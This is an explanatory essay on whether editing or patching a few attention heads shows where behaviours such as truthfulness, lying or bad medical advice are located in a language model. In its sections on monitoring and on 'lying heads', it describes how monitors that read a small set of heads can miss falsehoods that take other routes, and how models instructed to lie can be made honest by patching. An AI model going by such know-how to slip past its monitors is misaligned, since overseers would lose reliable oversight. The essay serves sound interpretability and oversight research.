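# What editing a few attention heads shows about where a language model's behaviour is located

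## Attention heads, edits and the meanings of "located"

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody decides in advance what each weight will do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One of their long-standing aims is to map behaviours, such as answering truthfully or refusing a dangerous request, to particular parts of the model. A localisation claim is a claim that a behaviour depends specially on a named set of model parts.

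Researchers usually support such a claim by changing something at the suspected place, often a handful of attention heads out of a thousand or so, and watching the model's answers. How much the experiment proves depends partly on how heads work and the kind of change made, but mostly on what the researchers mean by "located", which has at least five meanings.

### What a head does

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does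 no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP works on each position separately, so attention has to move information between positions. For example, when the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the model makes its prediction at the last token, "in". That token doesn't indicate Rome by itself, so attention has to move information about the Colosseum to that position.

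Attention heads are the parallel units that do the carrying. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a learned matrix, which gives one "value" vector per token. It then takes a weighted average of the values, with weights that depend on how well a "query" from the receiving position matches a "key" from each source position. That average is the head's output, o_h. Finally the head multiplies o_h by its own output matrix, W_h, and adds the product to the residual stream at the receiving position. For all the heads in one layer together:

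r′ = r + Σ_h W_h o_h

Here r is the residual stream before the attention block and r′ is the stream after it. The formula leaves out the MLP and layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Many descriptions of transformers instead stack the head outputs end to end and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two are equivalent, because splitting the large matrix into one block per head gives the same sum.

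Alpaca-7B, the model that Wang and Veitch (2025) used in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Each head's output has 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, so a single head can directly change the stream only within a 128-dimensional subspace. That still leaves room for many different edits, and each edit can affect the computation in every later layer.

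Because the formula adds the heads' contributions, replacing o_h with o_h + v changes the stream by exactly W_h v. This makes heads convenient to edit one at a time. But later layers receive only the sum, not each head's separate contribution, so a useful change made through one head might have been made through another.

### Kinds of edit

An edit is any deliberate change to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) or to its weights. The simplest kind, which researchers call steering, adds a fixed vector to an activation. *REAL* (2025) describes steering heads as a three-step procedure: select heads linked to a behaviour, compute a vector for each head from its activations, and add the vectors while the model generates text.

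Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with something uninformative. The replacement can be zero, the activation's average over a dataset, or its value on another input, which is called resampling. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning for most activations.

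Patching copies a part's activation from one run of the model into another. In one example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one part's activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so the patch doesn't disturb the model's handling of these, whereas an ablation would. On this description, resampling is patching done to disrupt the model's behaviour.

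Weight edits change the model itself, so they apply to every later input, not only to the current run. ROME, a well-known example, rewrites a single fact by making a small change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new answer.

### The four-step argument

Wang and Veitch reduce a large body of localisation research to one template:

1. Use some heuristic to find candidate parts.
2. Run the model on a set of inputs and record the activations there.
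3. Edit those activations and let the model generate new outputs.
4. If the behaviour changes in the expected way, count this as support for the localisation claim.

Inference-time intervention, which edits 16 of the 1,024 heads to make answers more truthful, fits the template closely. The only inference is in step four, which doesn't address any other part of the model, so a researcher can complete the procedure without checking whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere.

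The wording of the conclusion tends to hide this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than their evidence supported. The figure depends on how the annotators read verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments. Still, a reader who sees "the truthfulness heads" will probably infer more than "some heads from which truthfulness can be changed".

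### Five meanings of "located here"

| Meaning | What has to be true | A use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Some edit to this part changes the behaviour | Steering a model's answers |
| Sufficiency | Setting the part to the value it takes when the behaviour occurs produces the behaviour | Explaining how the model ordinarily arrives at the behaviour |
| Necessity | The behaviour fails without the part's normal contribution | Disabling a behaviour, or watching for it in one place |
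| Uniqueness | No other comparable set of parts passes the same test | Guarding one location and ignoring the rest |
| Storage | The part's own weights hold the information | Correcting or deleting a fact for good |

Control is the weakest of these meanings, and a successful edit establishes it almost by definition; Wang and Veitch call the evidence tautological. Some people want only control. A developer who steers a model towards truthful answers, for example, has to worry about side effects and unfamiliar prompts, but not much about whether the edited heads are special.

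Tests of sufficiency and control differ in where the inserted value comes from. A steering vector can be any value that works, including one the head would never produce by itself. A test of sufficiency uses a natural value, usually patched from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and pushes up "Prize". If the model is given random words but the neuron is set to the value it had on the real phrase, the model outputs "Prize", so the neuron's natural value is sufficient. Patching the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Yet the head was necessary in the original run, and the neuron's patched value already includes its contribution.

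In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define sufficiency more strictly. They hold everything outside the chosen parts at reference values and measure how much of the behaviour remains, so the rest of the model cannot contribute by responding to the patch.

Necessity runs the experiment the other way: start from a run that shows the behaviour, take the part's contribution away, and see what breaks. In the Nobel circuit the head is necessary without being sufficient. The reverse happens when either of two heads can do a job alone, since each then suffices and the model can spare either one. Neither property implies the other. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores:

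necessity = 1 − (performance with the parts ablated ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only those parts active ÷ normal performance

If a model scores 80 on a test and 20 after an ablation, the necessity score is 0.75. The paper adds that a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Researchers disagree about whether an ablation can establish necessity at all. Heimersheim and Nanda treat it as the natural test. Joshi and colleagues reply, in effect, that a lower average over many prompts shows only the edit's average effect, while necessity is a claim that a particular answer would have been different without the part. Such a claim must specify what stays fixed when the part is removed. The objection has less force for language models than in history or medicine, because a researcher can run the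 same prompt again with the part removed, while a historian or a doctor cannot rerun a case. It still applies, because the researcher must choose what to put in the part's place, and zero, an average and a resampled value may lead to different conclusions.

The differences between these meanings matter when an operator wants to monitor a model. Suppose the operator watches 16 heads to catch the model when it is about to say something false. If falsehoods can also reach the output by another route, the heads may look normal while the answer is wrong. A classifier reading those heads could still do well on familiar inputs, but it would rely on a correlation that might break. So Wang and Veitch hold that monitoring through a small set of heads needs the location to be unique, or at least necessary. Being able to control the model by editing those heads does not show that ordinary falsehoods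 pass through them.

Monitoring does not always depend on localisation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a case in which a cue influenced a model's answers and monitoring succeeded, although seven activation-patching tests, taken together, failed to find a compact site for the cue's influence. The paper calls this case "monitorable but not compactly localized under the tested methods". The tests may have been too limited to find the mechanism. Either way, monitoring only a few named heads is enough only if those heads are necessary for the behaviour.

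Showing that a location is unique requires evidence about places the researcher did not pick, and a decision about which alternatives count as comparable, perhaps other sets of 16 heads or any set of parts of similar size. A part can be necessary without being the only location, as in the Nobel circuit, which has both a necessary head and a necessary neuron. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that patching studies commonly leave unstated, including that the targeted parts account for every causal pathway and that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel one. Its example is a much-cited study of how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, identifies which of two named people receives something. The researchers patched a group of attention heads and did not say whether the circuit they found was the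 only route.

Storage concerns weights, whereas the other four meanings concern activations. A head may only move information that is stored elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing information between positions, while MLPs often recall facts. Editing a head that carries "Rome" to the end of the sentence could therefore change the answer even if no weight in that head stores the fact. This hardly matters for steering, but it matters a great deal for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, because the knowledge would remain and another head could still retrieve it. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore analyses the parameters of heads and neurons as well as their activations, aiming to trace a behaviour to its source.

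### How much a successful edit should count

The natural measure of evidence here is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the claim is false)

The odds after a result are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, as the LessWrong entry of that name explains. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

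Suppose a team suspects that 16 particular heads have a special role in truthfulness, and gives this a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. If the team is right, an edit at those heads has a 95% chance of working. Assume also that edits at ordinary heads almost never work, so the chance is only 5% if the team is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 95 ÷ 5 = 19. A successful edit moves the odds to 19 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 83%.

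If edits work at most places in the model, and a mistaken team would see success 90% of the time, the ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. The same successful edit then raises the probability only from 20% to 21%. The team can't tell from its own data which situation it is in, because the edit works and the graph looks equally good in both.

In the second situation a failure would have been more informative than the success. It has a 5% chance if the team is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong, so it would halve the odds and bring the probability down to about 11%. (In practice a failed edit may only mean a clumsy edit.)

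The ratio also depends on what "located" means. A working edit settles whether changing the heads can control the behaviour, but it may be almost no evidence that the behaviour is located only in those heads. People who argue about whether an experiment "showed localisation" are sometimes just weighing it against different claims.

No theory of transformers supplies these percentages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* points out that scientists often, but not always, agree on likelihoods, and that when they disagree, the rule still applies to each person's own numbers. So two careful researchers could draw quite different conclusions from the same successful edit if one thinks edits rarely work and the other thinks they usually do. They can settle much of this by trying equally good edits at other heads, which measures the bottom half of the fraction.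 Wang and Veitch did this for truthfulness and found that the best edits at randomly drawn heads often worked as well as those at the heads the search had picked.

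## How researchers pick a few heads and edit them

There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 heads from 1,024, which is too many to test. Researchers instead score heads one at a time, or build up a set step by step, and then edit the highest-scoring heads. Some score a head by what a classifier can read from it, and others by how the model's answers change when they edit it. A head can score high on one measure and low on the other.

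### Ranking heads with probes

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method, inference-time intervention. They found that a classifier could use LLaMA-7B's activations to tell true answers from false ones, with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers. This suggested to them that the model had information it wasn't using in its answers, and they looked for a way to get it to use that information.

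They worked with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception (what happens if you smash a mirror, for instance). Each question comes with several true and false answers, which makes 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. The method has five steps:

1. Run each pair through the model and record every head's output, o_h, at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from o_h whether the answer is true. Train on four fifths of the pairs and measure accuracy on the rest.
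3. Rank the heads by accuracy and keep the top K.
4. For each selected head, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. This gives a direction, θ_h.
5. While the model writes, shift the head's output along that direction at every new token:

o_h → o_h + α σ_h θ_h

Here σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ_h, so the edit shifts each head's output in proportion to how much it normally varies. The researcher chooses the strength, α.

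Li and colleagues tested different numbers of heads (K) and edit strengths (α) on 81 questions and chose 48 heads, just under 5% of the model's total, and a strength of 15. Wang and Veitch mistakenly give the original number of heads as 16, which is how many they edited in their own replication.

The edit raised the main score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. That score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to every question. Li and colleagues used half of the questions to pick heads and directions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The 81 questions used to tune two settings seem to have been in the test as well, but tuning two settings on so few questions is unlikely to explain a doubling of the score. With no further tuning,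 the edit also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

Their case for picking out a few heads starts from the probes. On many heads the probe did no better than chance, while on the best one, the 18th head in layer 14, it reached 83.3%. If only some heads have much to do with truthfulness, editing the others would disturb the model for nothing. Li and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B, tuning the strength separately for each kind of edit:

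| Edit | True × informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Selected heads, random direction | 31.2% |
| Selected heads, the probe's own direction | 34.8% |
| Selected heads, difference of means | 42.3% |
| All heads | 35.4% |
| Equally many single dimensions, picked from any head | 39.2% |

So the direction matters a great deal, and editing the selected heads works better than editing all of them. Li and colleagues conclude that a subset of heads seems to play an "outsized role", though they don't claim to understand the edit's mechanism. But no comparison in the table applies the edit to 48 other heads, since each one either keeps the selected heads or drops head selection altogether. The experiment gives evidence that behaviour is "located" in these heads in the sense of control, but little evidence about the other four meanings.

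Two of their own results also complicate the ranking. The probe's direction is the best one for reading truth from a head, yet it was much worse for changing answers than the difference of means. And when they trained one probe on all the heads together, it reached 84.4%, only about a point above the best single head. Perhaps that head has nearly all the information. Or perhaps many heads have overlapping copies of it, in which case the top 48 are a choice among near-equals. (Wang and Veitch later got far better results at probe-selected heads by training the edit, so the difference of means was not the best available edit either.)

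A method that steers a model well on one benchmark may not work in harder settings. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of steering methods on tasks such as following instructions and using tools. The methods often failed to produce the intended behaviour and could make the model much worse at the task. Prompting beat every steering method at following instructions on all three models tested.

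Sometimes a probe search finds no small set of heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) describes probing all 960 heads of a model for information about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The top 48 heads had only 15.8% of the total signal, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. That total is rough, because it sums the probe scores of individual heads and so counts shared information more than once. Still, a researcher who edited only the top 48 would have had a list of "calibration heads" without knowing that most of the signal was elsewhere.

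### Leaving out one head at a time

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, searched for heads mainly by patching. They asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether easy statements were true, once after telling it to be honest and once after telling it to lie. It judged science statements correctly 96.2% of the time when told to be honest and 4.4% of the time when told to lie. Confusion would have produced a score near chance, so the model must have been distinguishing true statements from false ones to answer wrongly so often.

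Campbell and colleagues then copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. Other methods identified roughly the same layers. Probes trained on the honest run often worked on the lying run in earlier layers, but after about layer 23 many of them were wrong most of the time. Erasing linear information about truth did the most damage in layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. They suggest that the model first represents whether the statement is true and then flips that representation.

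Those five layers contain 320 heads. To narrow them down, the team left out one head at a time and patched the rest, testing on a sample of 50 statements. Leaving out a head lowered accuracy for only 46 of the 320, or 0.9% of all the heads in the model.

Patching only the 46 heads gave 83% accuracy on the full set of science statements. Campbell and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 64%, which was the score from patching all 320 heads. The unpatched lying model scored 4.4%. They suspect that patching fewer heads worked better because some of the other heads work against the honest answer, or because patching so much at once adds noise.

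Patching the 46 heads also worked fairly well on material that wasn't used to choose them. With a different lying prompt, patching them gave between 89% and 99% accuracy on all six topics. With the original prompt, the results were more mixed. Accuracy was 69% on cities but only 40% on inventions, where the honest model scored 81%. Patching in the opposite direction, from the lying run into the honest one, cut accuracy on science statements from 96% to 19.5%. With another lying prompt, accuracy fell only to 71%.

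Because the patched values are ones the model produces naturally, the result is evidence that these heads are sufficient for the behaviour, at least for some prompts. But the location is larger than "forty-six heads" suggests. Patching them at the last token alone gave just 8.8%, and the full effect needed 20 or more tokens, so the edit replaces up to 1,150 vectors.

The search was coarse because it used only 50 statements. One changed answer moves accuracy by two points, so a single statement could put a head on the list. Leaving a head out also tests whether the patch works without it, not whether the model can lie without it. If two heads carried the same signal, leaving out either one might change nothing, and both would miss the list. Campbell and colleagues compared the 46 heads with the whole block but not with 46 random heads from the same five layers, which would have been an easy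 test.

It is also unclear what information the heads carry. The two runs had different instructions, so the patch may just transfer the instruction to be honest. Campbell and colleagues do not determine whether the flip they saw reflects truth, intent or something about the answer tokens.

### Building a set greedily

A greedy search picks the single best head, then the head that helps most in combination with it, then a third to go with those two, and so on. Finding 12 heads out of 1,024 this way takes about 12,000 trials, but the search can miss a pair of heads that help only when edited together.

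In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) set the outputs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero and selected the heads whose removal most reduced lying. They measured lying as the probability of a wrong answer when the prompt asks for one, and hallucination as the probability of a wrong answer when it doesn't. They chose questions on which the model hallucinated less than 10% of the time and lied more than 90% of the time. Zeroing 12 heads reduced lying to the level of hallucination.

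In one example, the team asked the model who Jeff Bezos is and told it to make up an answer, and it described a line cook from New Orleans. After they zeroed 20 heads, it described him as the founder of Amazon. When they removed the 64 heads in layers 13 and 15 one at a time, most removals had little effect, and they saw a similar pattern in a Qwen model. They conclude that lying depends on "very specific dedicated building blocks".

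Zeroing the 12 heads is evidence that the set as a whole is necessary for this kind of lying. Huan and colleagues also found that the model picks up words such as "lie" from the prompt around layers 11 and 12. If some of the 12 heads carry that instruction forward, zeroing them would make the model answer as though nobody had asked it to lie. That wouldn't necessarily stop a lie the model told for some other reason.

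Huan and colleagues also tested their heads less thoroughly than Campbell and colleagues did. They describe no separate questions for checking the 12 heads, and they give only one example of the effect on longer answers. They plot lying against the number of selected heads removed, but show no matching curve for random heads. They measured the effect on general knowledge for a steering vector, but not for the zeroed heads.

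An exploratory experiment that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026 added several of these checks. The researcher ran the same prompts through two versions of a Qwen model, a clean one and one fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and pasted activations from the clean model into the other. Of the 1,008 parts available (784 heads and 224 slices of MLP), the researcher kept the 200 that fine-tuning had changed most, pasted each one separately, and then built a set greedily, rejecting any part that hurt the model's score on ordinary science questions too much.

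The search selected 17 heads and no MLP slices. A language model then rated answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which model had produced each one. It rated 27 of the patched model's answers safe, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model and 30 for the clean model. On a multiple-choice test, patching the 17 heads shifted the model towards safe answers by 8.0 logits (a logit is the raw score a model gives an option), compared with 1.5 for 17 randomly chosen parts.

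That supports sufficiency, with some reservations. The random parts were not tested on written answers. Editing the 17 heads also raised the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with only 0.2 for the random parts, so some of the medical gain may come from the edit favouring correct answers in general. Putting three safe example answers in the prompt, without any edit, produced 23 safe answers.

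The experiment shows why where a change is stored is a separate question from which parts of the model pass on its effects. According to the researcher, the fine-tuning had worked by changing MLP weights. The heads passed on the effects of that change, and replacing their outputs blocked most of them. The parts that fine-tuning had altered most were, if anything, slightly less likely than others to affect the behaviour.

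### Reading a location off the edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into changes to a model's weights. They first compute the average difference between a layer's outputs on, say, truthful and hallucinated answers. They then score every head and every MLP neuron by how well its typical output lines up with that difference:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

Here v is the steering vector, W is the matrix through which the part writes to the residual stream, and μ is the part's average input. A score near 1 means that the part usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a score near −1 means that it pushes against it. The score then sets the strength of the edit:

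λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρa, 0) ÷ (ρ(1 − a))

The researcher chooses ρ, which limits the overall size of the edits, and a, which controls how many parts are left unedited. With ρ = 0.4 and a = 0.9, the cut-off is 0.36, so a head with a score of 0.3 gets no edit and one with a score of 0.5 gets an edit of strength 3.5. The method selects the heads that score above the cut-off, so nobody has to name them in advance.

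Editing LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct this way raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model preferred the true answer from 40.3% to 53.1%, but its average on three unrelated benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. Sun and colleagues used separate data to build the vector, tune the settings and test the result. The best edits for truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while the best edits for shortening a model's reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons. They interpret these patterns as showing "which components mediate each target behavior". As support, they report that editing only attention improved truthfulness more than editing only MLPs did.

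Saying that a few heads "mediate" truthfulness is a stronger claim than saying that editing them controls it. A high value of *a* guarantees few edits wherever truthfulness is located, so the map is sparse partly because of the formula. It is also sparse because the team tuned *a* by results, and the tuning favoured sparse edits for truthfulness and dense ones for reasoning. But they also tried a dense edit for truthfulness, with *a* set to zero. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, it scored slightly higher than the sparse edit on both TruthfulQA (58.0% against 57.0%) and the unrelated benchmarks (45.1% against 44.4%). It is hard to say that a few heads mediate truthfulness in that model when editing everything works as well.

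After the dense edit, LLaMA-3 scored 0% on the unrelated benchmarks, which Sun and colleagues take as proof that edits need to be sparse. Yet its TruthfulQA score rose to 58.0%, higher than with the sparse edit. If a model this damaged can score higher on TruthfulQA, a higher score is weak evidence about where truthfulness is located.

Sun and colleagues also compared their method with inference-time intervention on refusing dangerous requests, and theirs did better. They point out that each method picked its own parts of the model to edit, so the comparison can't show whether theirs did better because it picked better parts or because it edited them in a better way. Changing a head's weights also doesn't show that the behaviour was stored there before, since the edit could have added it.

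### Whether the score picks heads that matter

All these searches depend on a score. Researchers can check a score that takes little compute by removing heads and measuring how much performance on the task drops. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports this check for nine tasks on a model with 1,024 heads. Researchers used a routing score to pick ten heads per task, 90 in all. Of these, 31 were among the 100 heads whose removal hurt performance on the task most. Random picks would have produced about nine, so the score was informative, but about two thirds of the heads picked with it were outside the top 100. In a sparse version of the model, 46 of the 90 were in the top 100.

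*ObserverBench* (2026) first ranks 784 heads by how strongly they attend to the right item in the prompt, a score that takes little compute. It then removes each of the top 32 individually and keeps eight. The researchers fixed these steps in advance, then tested the eight on 256 new prompts against control heads from the same layers. Removing the eight did much more damage than removing the controls. This is good evidence that the eight matter, but some of the 752 heads that the search never removed might matter just as much.

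An effect that holds on new prompts and exceeds random controls may still not show what the heads do. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), researchers picked five of 144 heads for their role in copying text. The ranking of heads was almost the same on new data, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the five heads' effect on copying. But removing the five heads also hurt arithmetic. After the researchers subtracted that damage, the remaining effect was 0.139 nats (a unit of log-probability), within the range of −0.130 to 0.163 that covered most random draws. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage can affect almost anything the model does.

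## Finding the best possible edit at a chosen location

When an edit works at some heads and not at others, the reason may be a difference between the heads or in the quality of the edits. Inference-time intervention computes each edit with a rule of thumb, the difference of means, which may not work equally well at every head. Wang and Veitch argue that a fair test compares the best possible edit at each location. When they used training to find these edits, the advantage they had measured for the selected heads mostly disappeared.

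### With rule-of-thumb edits, the selected heads win

Wang and Veitch first repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, using 60% of the TruthfulQA questions for training. They probed every head much as Li and colleagues had, but added an unrelated question after each answer, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

For comparison, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads. They computed the difference-of-means edit for each set in the same way and tried a range of strengths. Language models fine-tuned as judges scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness.

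The selected heads did much better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch don't name the statistical test. It must have used more than the selected set's rank against the 16 random sets, perhaps the scores at several strengths, because any set has a 1 in 17 chance (about 6%) of ranking first by chance alone.

This result includes a control that Li and colleagues didn't run, but it is weaker evidence for localisation than it looks, because the probe's accuracy and the edit's direction both come from the same activations. If a head's average output is nearly the same on true and false answers, its probe will do badly and the head will rank low. The difference between its two averages will also be mostly sampling noise, so the edit will push in a more or less random direction. Li and colleagues had already found that random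 directions barely help, even at selected heads.

So the heads that rank low also tend to get bad edits. A better direction might exist at such a head, because anything the head writes to the residual stream can affect later layers, even if its usual output has nothing to do with truth. The difference of means can't find such a direction.

### Turning truthfulness into a training target

To train an edit, Wang and Veitch needed a number for training to reduce. They paired each question's true answers (y⁺) in TruthfulQA with its false ones (y⁻) to make 6,560 training pairs, about 13 per question. Developers use data of the same form to train chatbots on human preferences, but in that case a person chooses the better answer in each pair, while Wang and Veitch used the benchmark's labels.

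The training method was identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced. It balances giving preferred answers against staying close to the original model. Let π(y) be the probability that the edited model gives to answer y, π₀(y) the original model's probability, and p(y) the chance that a rater prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. IPO looks for the π that maximises

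average p(y) − τ × KL(π, π₀)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets how much that distance costs. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(p(y)/τ) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling cancels when we compare two answers:

log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − log[π₀(y⁺)/π₀(y⁻)] = [p(y⁺) − p(y⁻)] ÷ τ

Call the left-hand side the shift, s. It measures how far the edit has moved the odds towards the truthful answer. Suppose there are only two answers and the rater always prefers the truthful one. Against an alternative drawn at random from the two, the truthful answer wins three quarters of the time (a tie with itself counts as half a win), and the false answer wins one quarter. The right-hand side is then ½ ÷ τ, which gives the training loss for one pair:

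loss = (s − 1/(2τ))²

Training minimises this squared gap, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues do. Wang and Veitch print "argmax" in front of their version, but this must be a slip, because maximising the gap would push the model further from the target.

Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.5 the target shift is 1, which means multiplying the odds of the truthful answer by e, or about 2.7. At 0.1 the target is 5, and the factor is about 148. If the original model made a false answer ten times as likely as the true one, reaching the target at τ = 0.5 would still leave the false answer nearly four times as likely, while reaching it at τ = 0.1 would make the true answer about 15 times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes the general point that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still prefer the wrong answer if it started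 with a strong enough bias.

Wang and Veitch use IPO because it has a fixed target, which an older method, direct preference optimisation, lacks. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when one answer always wins, direct preference optimisation drives the losing answer's probability towards zero, however large τ is. In Wang and Veitch's data the truthful answer always wins. They wanted the model to become more truthful without becoming less informative, so they needed a method that at some point stops pushing the two answers' probabilities apart.

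### Confining the edit to chosen heads

IPO specifies what the edit should achieve, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form it can take. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a model's weights and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix being adapted. The product starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank as low as one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose full matrices have a rank of up to 12,288.

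At rank 1 the two thin matrices are just vectors, a and b. Wang and Veitch add their product to W, the output matrix that takes the stacked outputs of a layer's 32 heads, o, into the residual stream:

(W + b aᵀ) o = W o + (a·o) b

The first term is what the layer wrote before the edit. The second adds a fixed vector, b, with strength a·o, a number that depends on the heads' output at that token. So this change to the weights is also a kind of steering. Inference-time intervention also adds a fixed vector, but with the same strength every time.

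This doesn't yet confine the edit to particular heads, because b is a vector in the residual stream, where all the heads' contributions are already mixed together. Wang and Veitch get around this by writing the added vector as Wb instead of b. As long as W is invertible, this loses nothing, since every vector in the stream equals Wb for some b. The update becomes

r′ = r + W o + (a·o) Σ_h W_h b_h

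Now b has 32 blocks of 128 numbers, one per head, and block b_h acts exactly like a vector added to head h's output. Editing only certain heads means training their blocks with the IPO loss and keeping the rest at zero. This can be done for any set of heads, whatever their probe scores.

### Random heads often do as well

Wang and Veitch first trained an edit on all the heads. It achieved a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than inference-time intervention, and they took this as the best result any edit could be expected to reach. Li and colleagues had found that editing every head did worse than editing a selected few, but Wang and Veitch's result shows that this finding applies to edits made with the difference of means and doesn't limit what other edits to the full set of heads can achieve.

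They then trained edits at the 16 selected heads, at the same random sets as before, and at 24 single heads drawn at random:

| Heads edited | Rule-of-thumb edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | No better than the selected heads | Nearly perfect balance |
| 16 selected | Clear improvement | About as good as training all heads |
| 16 random | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the selected heads |
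| One random | Not reported | 5 of 24 about as good as training all heads |

The trained edit at the selected heads changes under 2% of the heads and does about as well as editing all of them. The row for random sets shows that many of them can do the same, including sets that had looked useless with the rule-of-thumb edit, so the result at the selected heads is not good evidence for localisation by itself. Wang and Veitch conclude that the earlier gap came mostly from poor edits.

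Testing single heads was meant to address the objection that 16 heads might leave so much room that some good edit is bound to exist. Five single heads worked, and none of them had high probe accuracy. So a probe isn't a reliable guide to where a good edit exists, and even a very narrow edit that works almost perfectly may not identify a unique location.

Wang and Veitch give a p-value for the difference they found with rule-of-thumb edits, but no test of how similar the results of trained edits are at random and selected heads. Saying that random heads are "often" as good also means that some random sets did worse. If the selected heads work reliably and random ones work most of the time, a success at the selected heads is still slight evidence for them. Their statement that it provides "no evidence" is therefore a little too strong.

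The trained edits may also have beaten the rule of thumb partly because they were trained on plenty of data. When Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions, fine-tuning all the weights on correct answers scored 36.1%, while inference-time intervention scored 43.5%. The fine-tuning used a different training method from the trained edits, so the comparison is only rough evidence, but a simple rule may well beat a trained edit when there are few examples.

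The selected heads kept a slight advantage over random heads on multiple-choice questions, which test whether the model gives the listed true answer a higher probability than the listed false ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have a special role in what the model "knows", even if they have none in what it writes. A model can rank a true answer above a false one while giving both a tiny probability, and then write something else. Wang and Veitch don't consider the advantage rigorous evidence that even knowledge is localised.

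This advantage may matter more than they allow, because the selected heads did better on the measure closest to the training objective. The IPO loss concerns the relative probability of listed answers, which is closer to what the multiple-choice score measures than to what the model writes freely.

### How good the "optimal" edits are

The trained edits are the best that one training procedure found, and better ones may exist. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. An edit that works at a random head shows that a good edit exists there, but if training fails at the other 19 heads, there may be no good edit at those heads or the procedure may have failed to find one.

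Rank-1 training can fail to find the best edit at a given location. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) reports that when a rank-1 LoRA was trained from five random starting points on a model that handles images and text, some runs were competitive and others collapsed. Choosing the starting direction more carefully cut the spread between runs nearly fivefold. Wang and Veitch found that edits to fewer heads needed a higher learning rate, and their rate for a single head was 20 times their rate for all heads. But they list the same rate for every single-head edit, not one tuned to each head. Several attempts at each of the 19 heads might have raised the count above five.

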